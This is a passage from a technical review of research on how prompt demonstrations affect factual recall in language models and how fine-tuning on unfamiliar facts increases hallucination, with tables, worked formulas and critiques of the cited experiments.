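The prompt doesn't state the relation. To continue with Ottawa, the model has to infer that each pair is a country and its capital, then recall Canada's capital from its weights. However, both pairs also fit "country and largest city", which would make Toronto the right continuation. Replacing Japan → Tokyo with Turkey → Ankara rules out that reading, because Turkey's largest city is Istanbul.

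Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, describe the effect of examples as an average over possible readings of the prompt. With a limited number of readings h, their formula becomes

p(answer | question, demonstrations) ≈ Σ p(answer | question, h) × q(h | demonstrations)

where q is the weight that a reading gets once the model has processed the demonstrations. Suppose a model gives Ottawa a probability of 0.9 if the prompt is about capitals and 0 if it is about largest cities. With Paris and Tokyo as the examples, each reading might get a weight of 0.5, so Ottawa's probability is 0.45. With Paris and Ankara, the weight on capitals might rise to 0.95, and Ottawa's probability rises to 0.86.

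Suppose the last line asks about Palau, and the model has barely learned that its capital is Ngerulmud, giving that answer a probability of 0.05 under the capitals reading. The better examples raise q but don't supply the missing fact, so the answer's overall probability rises only from 0.025 to 0.048. The model will now nearly always interpret the line as asking for a capital, but its answer will still be wrong about 95% of the time.

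Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine how a network could carry out these steps. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a very small transformer, the type of network used in current language models. It has one attention head, which blends information from earlier tokens, and one layer that stores facts as triplets such as (France, capital, Paris). Given any two members of a triplet, this layer returns the third.

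At the end of the prompt, attention combines the tokens of the two example pairs, France and Paris, and Turkey and Ankara. Each pair activates the relations that link its members, and the relation that fits both pairs gets the highest score. The network then produces that relation as an intermediate token, combines it with Canada, and retrieves the answer.

For this to work, the blend must preserve which city goes with which country. If all four tokens had equal weight, the blend would be the same whether the pairs were France–Paris and Turkey–Ankara or France–Ankara and Turkey–Paris. Huang and colleagues prove that training leads the network to give both members of a pair the same weight, and to give each pair a different weight.

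They assume that two pairs never fit more than one relation, which the Paris and Tokyo examples violate. Under this and other assumptions, the network reaches at least 99% accuracy, and the training data it needs grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of subjects. In their experiments, eight training sequences were often enough. The network had to output the relation first, and without training on that step, its accuracy could not exceed one third.

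Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, tested whether pretraining alone teaches a network to use such pairs. Their example is "Niagara Falls, Canada; Colosseum, Italy; Parthenon, ___". They pretrained a two-layer transformer on artificial "encyclopedia entries" for 256 subjects, each with eight types of attribute. The transformer learned the facts well enough to complete new entries but got almost nothing right when the prompt consisted only of pairs.

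The researchers then fine-tuned the network on lists of pairs for half of the subjects. Afterwards it could complete such lists for the other half too. The fine-tuning data contained no facts about those subjects, so the training must have given the network a new way to retrieve facts it had already stored.

In both papers, storing a fact and using examples to find it are separate abilities. Both networks are tiny, though, and large base models learn to use example pairs without special fine-tuning. The difference may arise because web text contains many lists and tables, whereas each artificial entry in Vasudeva's pretraining data covered just one subject.

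### How much examples helped base models

In 2020 OpenAI tested GPT-3 on three sets of closed-book questions with no examples, one example and a few-shot prompt. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports similar tests of Meta's first LLaMA models with up to 64 examples. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Base model | Test | No examples | 1 | 5 | Most examples |
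|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | – | 29.9 |
| GPT-3 175B | WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | – | 41.5 |
| GPT-3 175B | TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | – | 71.2 |
| LLaMA 7B | Natural Questions | 16.8 | 18.7 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
| LLaMA 13B | Natural Questions | 20.1 | 23.4 | 28.1 | 31.9 |
| LLaMA 33B | Natural Questions | 24.9 | 28.3 | 32.9 | 36.0 |
| LLaMA 65B | Natural Questions | 23.8 | 31.0 | 35.0 | 39.9 |
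| LLaMA 7B | TriviaQA | 50.0 | 53.4 | 56.3 | 57.6 |
| LLaMA 13B | TriviaQA | 56.6 | 60.5 | 63.1 | 64.0 |
| LLaMA 33B | TriviaQA | 65.1 | 67.9 | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| LLaMA 65B | TriviaQA | 68.2 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.0 |

Adding examples to the prompt doubled GPT-3's score on Natural Questions and nearly tripled it on WebQuestions, but added only 7 points on TriviaQA. OpenAI suggested that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike most of GPT-3's pretraining data.

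A fine-tuned version of T5, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, scored 36.6% on Natural Questions, higher than GPT-3 did even with a few-shot prompt. On WebQuestions, GPT-3's few-shot score of 41.5% fell between those of two fine-tuned versions of T5, at 37.4% and 44.7%. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 beat both versions even without examples. We can learn little about fine-tuning itself from these comparisons, because GPT-3 was 16 times as large as T5.

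Some of the improvement surely came from format. Touvron and colleagues used exact matching, which counts an answer as correct only if it has the same wording as a reference answer, so a base model that replied with a whole sentence could be right and get no credit. On Natural Questions, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA scored slightly lower than the 33-billion-parameter one with no examples, but 2.7 points higher with one example. The larger model probably scored lower without examples because its answers more often had the wrong form, since it is unlikely to have known less.

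Format is a less convincing explanation for the later gains. Five examples should be enough to show that the answer is a short name or date, yet going from 5 to 64 added 4.9 points to the largest LLaMA's score on Natural Questions and 0.4 points on TriviaQA. The extra examples may have shown how specific an answer the graders wanted, or they may have made stored facts easier to recall, but the scores aren't enough to tell which.

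### Whether instruction-tuned models still benefit

Instruction tuning already teaches a model to answer in the requested form, so examples should add less. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 partly support this, although they come from logic, mathematics and other puzzles rather than closed-book questions.

Qiu and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models on logic problems, first with no examples and then with eight solved ones:

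| Model | Medium: none | Medium: eight | Hard: none | Hard: eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 72.9% | 53.0% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.3% | 87.2% | 58.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 83.0% | 88.3% | 56.5% | 74.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 82.0% | 86.8% | 59.3% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 4 4B | 65.5% | 85.2% | 61.5% | 70.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90.2% | 91.5% | 87.3% | 85.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.8% | 86.9% | 73.3% | 71.5% |
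| Qwen 3.5 27B | 89.0% | 92.1% | 82.0% | 87.1% |

Every model did better with examples on the medium problems, but the larger Gemma 4 and both Qwen 3.5 models gained only 1–3 points. On the hard problems, two of these three newer models did slightly worse with examples. The examples included reasoning steps, so an older model may have gained by copying a method and not just an answer format.

For mathematics, *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that adding examples to the prompt gives recent models little or no improvement over zero-shot prompting. Better examples outperformed standard ones and beat the zero-shot score in one case, with Qwen2.5-72B on a set of competition problems. In general, though, the models could already solve the problems without examples.

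Examples still matter when the task is unfamiliar. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested models on a puzzle in which fruit names stand for points on a hidden map, whose layout the models could not have learned in pretraining. The models had to answer with little or no reasoning. With 32 examples, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80% right, substantially more than it did with no examples.

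None of these experiments shows whether examples still improve recall in the best current models. A question such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" already names the relation and makes the answer type obvious, so examples could help mainly by improving recall. GPT-3's modest gain on TriviaQA suggests that this benefit would be small for most well-phrased questions. Examples could help more with a table with unlabeled columns or a list whose rule the user hasn't stated.

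A model may also withhold a fact it can recall. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) got more truthful answers from Qwen3 models on topics censored in China by putting 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt. Adding more of these answers did not necessarily help.

### False examples

If examples mainly show the format and the kind of task, it might not matter much whether their answers are right. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this by putting 16 examples in the prompt and replacing the correct labels with random ones. They used classification tasks, such as judging sentiment, and multiple-choice tasks, on models from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, including GPT-3.

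Scores fell by only 0–5 points, with average losses of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered scores more, by 3–16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5–16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The models apparently used the examples to identify the possible labels and the kind of text, and relied on pretraining to link texts to labels.

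Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found a much larger effect when they made the labels wrong in a consistent way. In a news-sorting task, for instance, every sports story might be labelled "business" and every business story "technology". With 40 such examples, GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion parameters, averaged 37.4% accuracy over 14 datasets, compared with 65.5% with 40 correct examples. The drop was not just confusion, because on tasks with more than two labels the model chose the swapped label twice as often as it did with no examples.

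The researchers then read out what GPT-J would have predicted at each of its 28 layers. Until about layer 13, accuracy was similar with correct and false examples. After that, it rose with correct examples and fell with false ones. When the researchers skipped the layers after layer 16, accuracy with false examples rose from 37.4% to 47.7%, while accuracy with correct examples dropped by only 1.5 points.

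Most of the damage came from attention heads in the late layers. Switching off these heads worked almost as well as skipping the late layers. Some of them attend to the labels of earlier, similar examples and make the model more likely to repeat those labels. Removing five heads closed, on average, 39% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with false ones, with almost no loss when the examples were correct.

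When the labels were false, all 11 models in the study, including three instruction-tuned ones, did better at some earlier layer than at the last one. The size of the effect varied a lot. Skipping the late layers of GPT-NeoX, a larger open model, recovered less than one point. Even in GPT-J, the early layers were right less than half the time, so the later layers did not cause all of the errors.

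The two papers' results are mostly consistent. In a task with two labels, about half of randomly assigned labels are right by chance, and the wrong ones follow no rule. Consistently swapped labels follow a rule that a model can learn from the prompt. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, GPT-J's classification score also fell, by nearly 10 points. Halawi and colleagues used more examples, and on most datasets the harm from wrong labels grew as examples were added.

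Random labels lowered GPT-J's score by 15 points in Halawi's experiment with 40 examples, three times the largest typical loss that Min's group reported. The number of examples, the datasets and the scoring all differed, and any of these could explain the gap. Readers can't safely conclude from the earlier paper by Min's group that wrong labels are harmless.

*Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (2024) tested facts about the world rather than sentiment labels, using trivia questions. One of its false examples gave helium as the element with the symbol H. The experiment selected TriviaQA questions that a model answered correctly after good examples, but whose correct answer no longer ranked first after bad ones. The model had the answers to those questions stored, but the false examples caused it to rank other answers higher.

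The bad examples were headed "wrong answer", though, so a model that continued with a false answer was following the pattern accurately. The experiment shows that examples can override stored facts, but not how often an honest mistake in a prompt would do so.

### Correct examples that mislead

Examples can lower accuracy even when all of their answers are right. Qiu and colleagues gave models 32 correctly labeled sentences and asked them to judge the sentiment of another. They then reversed the meaning of the examples and updated the labels to match. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say ...", and its label changed from positive to negative.

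With all 32 examples edited, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 98.2% to 66.0% on ordinary sentences, and Llama 2 7B fell from 96.4% to 56.9%. In some cases the models did worse than with no examples. The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models hardly changed.

The instructions stated the task each time, so the models were probably still performing the intended task. Replacing the examples with sentences that had no sentiment, such as "The sun rises in the east", also did little damage. Qiu and colleagues think the edited examples suggested a different rule for the same task, in which the wording tends to mean the opposite of what it seems to.

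The order of the examples also mattered, but its effect varied by model. With 28 of the 32 examples edited, Llama 2 7B did worst when the edited ones were closest to the question, while Llama 3.1 8B did worst when they came first.

Something similar could happen with facts. Turkey → Ankara, Canada → Ottawa and Australia → Canberra are all correct, but they also fit the rule "a country and a city that is not its largest". Under that rule, France → Paris would be wrong. Including a few capitals that are also the largest city, such as Japan → Tokyo, would rule out this reading. Qiu's experiments did not cover factual recall, so it is unknown how often models make this mistake.

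### Examples the model knows and examples it does not

A correct example may contain a fact that the model could not have produced itself. Lee and colleagues suspected that such examples teach a model to make up plausible answers, while easy ones might encourage it to search its stored knowledge. They chose sets of five examples based on how well the model had already answered those questions. It had got all the answers right on the "known" examples, none on the "unknown" ones, and about half on the "half-known" ones.

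This was possible because each question had several correct answers. The scores below, out of 100, combine precision (the share of the model's answers that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct answers that the model finds).

| Test and model | Random examples | Unknown | Half-known | Known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Llama 2 | 18.0 | 17.2 | 18.5 | 18.3 |
| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | 20.0 | 20.3 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
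| QAMPARI, Llama 2 | 10.3 | 10.9 | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| QAMPARI, GPT-3.5 | 15.0 | 14.8 | 15.5 | 15.3 |
| QUEST, Llama 2 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| QUEST, GPT-3.5 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 5.4 |

These numbers only weakly support the claim in the paper's abstract that unknown examples reduce performance. Unknown examples did worse than known ones in four of the six rows and better in the other two. They also did better than random examples in three rows. The body of the paper more cautiously reports no clear winner between known and unknown examples.

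Half-known examples gave the highest score in every row, but they beat random ones by at most 1.6 points. Lee's group found the same ranking when they tested Llama 2 on school mathematics and on two tasks that involve judging whether one sentence follows from another. In those tests, a half-known set contained three problems that the model had solved and three that it had not. Known examples were the worst choice for mathematics, at 32.0% against 36.4% for half-known ones.

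A second experiment gives better evidence that familiarity matters. The researchers kept the example questions the same, showed only one correct answer to each, and varied which answer that was. For a question about who had been president of the United States, they could show a famous president or an obscure one. The more familiar the example answers were to Llama 2, the more accurate its own answers tended to be on all three tests. Overall scores were low because the model copied the format of the examples and gave just one answer to questions that had many.

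Neither experiment directly measured how often the models made things up. A low combined score can come from false answers or missing ones, so these experiments don't test the suspicion that unknown examples encourage invention. For prompt writers, whether the examples are known or unknown seems to matter much less than whether they are correct and resemble the real questions.

### Examples of mistakes and of abstaining

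A developer could also show a model the mistakes it should avoid. Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Med-HEAL*, tried this with 962 questions about hospital discharge summaries. The summaries were in the prompt, so the task was source-based. From a collection of earlier answers by a medical model, BioMistral, they retrieved examples involving the most similar patient notes. GPT-4o graded the answers:

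| Model | Zero-shot | Good example | Mistake with correction | Both | Self-critique and good example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 53.8% | 52.2% | 49.7% | 48.4% | 50.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 76.9% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 74.7% | 81.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.1% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.7% | 88.6% | 86.9% | 86.9% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.4% | 93.1% | 92.0% | 93.0% | 93.4% |

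Showing a past mistake and its correction lowered the score of every model, though often by very little. Good examples helped only Qwen3, by less than a point. BioMistral's losses may be partly due to its limit of about 4,000 tokens, since long patient notes left little room for an example.

The method in the last column worked better for four of the five models. Each model first answered without examples and then checked its answer for errors. If it found one, it wrote a new answer using its own description of the error and a good example. It then compared the two answers and kept the old one if the new one seemed worse. This took roughly three times as long as answering once.

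The paper's headline results show gains of 1.2 to 9.0 points after a correction for GPT-4o's grading errors. The gains were statistically significant for three of the five models. BioMistral gains 2.3 points in these results but loses 3 in the table above. The correction cannot turn a loss into a gain, because a higher raw score always gives a higher corrected score. The two sets of figures must come from different runs, or one of them contains a mistake.

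The results also don't show how much the example contributed to the improvement, because the comparison has no version with self-critique alone. Self-critique probably produced most of the improvement, since examples alone helped so little.

Finally, an example can show the model declining to answer. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested models on SimpleQA with four prompts that encouraged abstention more and more strongly, using firmer wording and more examples with the answer "UNANSWERED". They measured how often each model abstained and whether it abstained on the right questions. The second measure was the rank correlation between a question's chance of a refusal and its chance of a wrong answer. A value of 1 means that the model is most likely to refuse the questions it is most likely to get wrong.

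Across five open models, the difference in refusal rates between the most and least cautious runs was about as large as the average refusal rate. In the most cautious runs, a smaller share of the attempted answers was wrong, but the models also gave far fewer right answers, a difference equal to 80% of the average number. The rank correlation rose by only 7% on average, with changes in individual models ranging from −19% to +42%. Most models abstained more often without getting much better at choosing when to abstain. Because the wording and the examples changed together, the experiment can't show what effect the "UNANSWERED" examples would have had alone.

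## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

A bad training pair can affect every later answer, whereas a bad example in a prompt affects only the reply to that prompt. Suppose a training pair gives Michio Sugeno as the winner of the 2010 Rosenblatt Award. If the model's weights already encoded this fact, the pair mostly trains the model to answer such questions. Otherwise, it trains the model to produce a name that nothing in its weights supported.

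In 2023, John Schulman of OpenAI and several other researchers suggested that training a model on unfamiliar facts teaches it to invent answers. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, on EntityQuestions, a set of short questions built from Wikidata. Each question comes from a fact with three parts, such as (Paris, located in, France), which becomes "Where is Paris located?"

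### How SliCK sorts facts

The researchers first had to find out which facts the model already had. Using a method called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), they gave the base model each question in ten different prompts. Each prompt contained four randomly chosen demonstrations of the same relation, such as the birthplaces of four other people. For each prompt, the model generated one greedy answer, always taking the most probable next token, and 16 answers with some randomness. The question's category depends on which of the resulting 170 answers exactly match the reference answer.

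| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 random answers | Share of training questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All right | – | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Some right | – | 25% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | None right | At least one right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
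| Unknown | None right | None right | 34% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

This definition of knowledge is generous. A single right answer in 170 is enough to classify a fact as WeaklyKnown, and that could be luck when the question is about someone's occupation. The Unknown category is more reliable. Even after fine-tuning, models got at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right, so the model lacked nearly all of those facts.

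Gekhman and colleagues decided against using invented facts because an invented fact about a real person, such as a false birthplace for Barack Obama, may contradict something the model has stored. Training on it would then test how a model handles a changed fact, which may differ from learning a new one. Invented facts would have been simpler to use, since no model can know them.

### What happened over 50 epochs

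Every fine-tuning set had 6,142 question-answer pairs from 12 relations, and the share of Unknown pairs varied from none to all. Training ran for 50 epochs (passes through the data), and by the end the model reproduced every training answer. The researchers also recorded the "early stopping" result, from the epoch that scored best on a separate set of questions, usually after 5 to 10 epochs.

No person, place or answer in the test questions appeared in the training pairs, so fine-tuning could hardly have taught the model the test answers. If one fine-tuned model scored lower than another, it gave fewer of the facts the base model already had.

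The model learned Unknown pairs much more slowly than known ones. At early stopping it had learned most of the known pairs but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Accuracy on the test questions then fell as the model learned the rest of the Unknown pairs.

Sets with more Unknown pairs gave worse results at every stage of training, but they also contained fewer known pairs, which could have explained the difference. The researchers therefore deleted the Unknown pairs and trained on the rest, which cut a half-Unknown set to about 3,070 pairs. At early stopping this made almost no difference, so the Unknown pairs had neither helped nor harmed the models by that point. After 50 epochs the models trained without them were clearly better, and their lead grew with the share of Unknown pairs removed. Models trained only on known pairs lost very little between early stopping and epoch 50, so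 long training alone did not cause the damage.

Gekhman and colleagues summarised all their runs in one formula, with accuracy in percent:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known pairs learned ÷ all pairs) − 8.3 × (Unknown pairs learned ÷ all pairs)

Take a set that is half Unknown. If the model has learned 90% of the known pairs and 10% of the Unknown ones, the two fractions are 0.45 and 0.05:

36.9 + 7.3 × 0.45 − 8.3 × 0.05 = 39.8

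Once it has learned everything, both fractions are 0.5:

36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5 − 8.3 × 0.5 = 36.4

The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy between measurements, but it is only a rough fit. The real half-Unknown model scored 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% at the end, a drop of 4.2 points compared with 3.4 in the worked example. Both scores are higher than the formula's, which can't exceed 40.6% for any half-Unknown set. The formula also can't prove what caused the drop, because the number of pairs learned rises with training time. The deletion experiment is better evidence of the cause.

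Accuracy also fell by up to 6 points on seven relations that never appeared in training, compared with up to 14 points on the trained relations. Learning where an obscure village is could therefore make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

### Training on one category at a time

In another set of runs, each model was fine-tuned on pairs from only one category. The table gives accuracy on all test questions and on those the base model had answered most reliably.

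| Training pairs | All questions, early stopping | All questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions, early stopping | HighlyKnown questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

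After 50 epochs of fine-tuning on Unknown pairs alone, the model correctly answered just over half of the questions that the base model had got right with every prompt. Fine-tuning on WeaklyKnown pairs caused a similar but smaller drop in accuracy.

Fine-tuning on MaybeKnown pairs gave the best overall accuracy, 3.1 points above fine-tuning on HighlyKnown pairs at early stopping. Most of the gain came from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was 69.9% instead of 60.1%. Training on facts the model always recalls may give it too little practice with facts that are harder to recall. Lee and colleagues found that half-known examples also worked best as demonstrations in a prompt, though by a much smaller margin.

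With early stopping, fine-tuning on the natural mix of all four categories worked about as well as fine-tuning on MaybeKnown pairs alone, even though the mix included WeaklyKnown and Unknown pairs. A developer with a single task can therefore avoid most of the harm by stopping in time. This is harder in instruction tuning, which covers many tasks, because the best stopping point may differ by task.

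### Questions the model could never answer

The errors described so far were on questions the model could answer before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning also affects what a model outputs when it never had the answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied this with Llama 2 7B in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*.

In their explanation, a model that can't easily connect an unfamiliar training question with its answer can still lower its loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like. Suppose that half of the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions in the training data have the answer B and half have C. A model that gives each of the four letters a probability of 0.25 has a loss of −log 0.25 = 1.39 per question. If it gives B and C 0.5 each, the loss drops to 0.69, even though it still can't tell which of the two is right. The lowest-loss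 guess that ignores the question copies the mix of answers in the unfamiliar examples. Kang's group predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on this guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

They tested the prediction on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. In one training set, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, the answers to unfamiliar questions were all B or C, while the answers to familiar ones still used all four letters. Both fine-tuned models favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second model's approached 50% each for B and C.

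Kang and colleagues' "unfamiliar" covers much more than "Unknown" does in SliCK. They counted an MMLU question as unfamiliar if the base model gave the right letter a probability below about 70%, and a TriviaQA question as unfamiliar if the model answered it wrongly more than six times out of twelve. A fact that the model produced five times out of twelve would therefore be unfamiliar by their definition but known by that of Gekhman's group.

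The two groups also describe different errors. The error in the PaLM experiment is the loss of a known answer. For example, a model might be able to name Kazuo Ishiguro as a Nobel laureate before fine-tuning but not afterwards. A model that never had the fact about Sugeno can't lose it, but fine-tuning can still affect whether it answers with an invented name, a vague remark or "I don't know". A falling error rate therefore doesn't show that a model has kept its facts.

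### Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know"

If a model copies the answers in its unfamiliar training examples, a developer can change what it copies by changing those answers. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on TriviaQA. They trained the first on the correct answer to every question. For the second, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". For the third, they used "I don't know" equally often but for randomly chosen questions.

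As the test questions became less familiar, the first model gave more wrong answers, while the second replied "I don't know" more often. The third abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Selective abstention therefore depended on putting the "I don't know" labels on questions that this particular model found hard, not on the number of labels. A training set labelled for one model would probably suit another less well.

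Gekhman and colleagues tried the same replacement on their half-Unknown set. They report accuracy only on the questions that the model answered, but the figures can be converted to results per hundred questions:

| Training answers | Stage | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Early stopping | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| Original | 50 epochs | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" for Unknown | Early stopping | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
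| "I don't know" for Unknown | 50 epochs | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

With early stopping, the new labels removed about 35 wrong answers per hundred questions, but also about 7 right ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

Replacing the labels also reduced the damage from long training, presumably because the model no longer had new facts to learn. After 50 epochs, right answers had fallen by about 2 per hundred questions, compared with 4 under the original labels. The paper reports no loss because accuracy on answered questions was 61.8% at both stages, but the model answered fewer questions at the later stage.

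### When a whole type of fact is new

The PaLM experiment mixed known and Unknown facts about the same relation. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, asked what happens when all the facts of one type are new. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major, and first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on reworded biographies of 2,000 of them. Those facts became known, and the facts about the other 1,000 people stayed unknown. The facts about half of the known people were held out and used only for testing.

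A baseline model then learned to answer questions about all four attributes, using only known people. Each of four other models learned from questions about unknown people for one attribute and known people for the other three. Accuracy on held-out facts about the attribute taught with unknown people fell by more than half in every case, for example from 54.9% to 25.2% for birth years and from 44.2% to 17.9% for universities. Accuracy on the other three attributes barely fell.

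Dang's group repeated this with other models and training lengths. The table shows how much of the baseline's accuracy was lost, averaged over the four attributes. The last column covers real questions from EntityQuestions.

| Model | Epochs | Same attribute | Other attributes | Real questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 51.9% | 2.5% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3 | 54.3% | 2.7% | 17.7% |
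| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5 | 53.5% | 1.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20 | 48.5% | 7.7% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3 | 49.8% | 1.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 80.6% | 2.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 | 74.0% | 2.6% | 9.7% |

The larger models lost more on the affected attribute, although they trained with different settings. Values in the last column varied a lot between attributes, so small differences there mean little. In a similar test with real facts from four Wikidata relations, the 1.5B model lost 37% of its accuracy on the affected relation.

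A few known examples of the same type of fact helped a great deal. When Dang and colleagues replaced some of the known facts about an attribute with unknown ones and kept the rest, accuracy declined slowly at first, then sharply once unknown facts dominated. When they discarded the rest, accuracy was very low even when the unknown replacements numbered only 5% or 10% of the original examples. They conclude that an entirely unfamiliar type of fact does more harm than a high overall share of unfamiliar facts.

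Part of this result may have another explanation. Discarding the known examples also removes the model's practice in answering that type of question about people it has read about. Testing a model trained without any questions about the attribute would have separated the effect of missing practice from that of harmful examples, but the shares tested ran from 5% to 100%, so no such model was included. The training lengths also suggest that practice matters. The 1.5B model had learned about half of the unknown facts after 3 epochs and more than 95% after 20, yet the loss on the affected attribute was about the same. In the PaLM experiment, by contrast, the loss grew with the number of unknown facts learned. Missing practice is a poorer explanation for the lower scores on real questions, which have nothing to do with the invented people.

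The researchers also built tasks that require some reasoning, such as working out the tenth anniversary of a person's death. The model writes down the year of death, then adds ten. After the model was trained on this task with people it did not know, its accuracy on the same task fell from 67.7% to 9.1%, while its accuracy on the other eleven reasoning tasks stayed within 2 points of the baseline. Across all twelve versions of the experiment, accuracy on the affected task fell by 6.5 to 58.6 points.

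On average, this reduced accuracy more on direct questions about the attributes than on the other reasoning tasks, but the evidence is rather noisy. Accuracy on questions about majors was 29.7% for the baseline and ranged from 15.7% to 35.5% across the twelve variants, so it sometimes improved. On the real questions, accuracy started at 28.6% and stayed between 26.6% and 29.0%.

### Repeating the experiment on newer models

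In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the original single-model study with three open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They measured the loss of old knowledge directly by tracking held-out HighlyKnown facts instead of relying on overall test accuracy. The training data consisted of 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts.

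The smallest model's accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first one or two epochs, then fell to 78% as the model learned the Unknown facts. When the training data contained only HighlyKnown facts, its accuracy ended at 96%. The two larger models ended at 85–86% with Unknown facts and 95–97% without them. Accuracy fell more on facts the models had known less securely from the start, dropping by 18 to 21 points on MaybeKnown facts in all three models, for example from 63% to 45% in Llama.

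Training only on well-known facts also did harm. In the smallest model, it lowered accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from about 16% to 4–5%, while accuracy stayed near 14% when the training data included Unknown facts. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on well-known facts makes barely stored ones even harder to retrieve.

They also fine-tuned the smallest model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and replies in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on held-out facts rose from 82.0% to a peak of 86.9%, then fell to 79.5%. The final accuracy was about 7 points below the peak but only 2.5 below the starting point, so ordinary instruction data reduced accuracy much less than a set that was half new facts. Two changes to the training procedure, freezing part of the network and self-distillation, prevented most of the loss.

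*Gradual Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested the advice to train on MaybeKnown facts, using LoRA, whereas Gekhman's group had updated all the weights. Test accuracy rose from 29.9% to 33.0% for Qwen2-7B and from 31.6% to 39.2% for Llama 3 8B. But Qwen could no longer give a correct greedy answer for 3,192 (9%) of the 34,426 facts that had been HighlyKnown. For Llama, the number was 381, about 1%.

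SliCK uses random prompts, so some facts change category each time the test is run. Li and colleagues measured this by testing a model twice with no training in between. About 9% of HighlyKnown facts dropped to MaybeKnown but none dropped lower, so retesting does not explain Qwen's 3,192 lost facts. The improvements are less certain. After training, 10,439 of Qwen's 97,841 WeaklyKnown and Unknown facts had moved up, although none of them had been in the training data. Retesting alone moved 5,285 up, about half as many.

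A model seems less likely to forget a fact it already knows during fine-tuning if the training data includes that fact. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) examined 43 biomedical terms whose database identifiers a model could already give. During fine-tuning, the model forgot the identifiers of terms in the training data at about a tenth of the rate of those left out, though the exact ratio is uncertain with so few terms.

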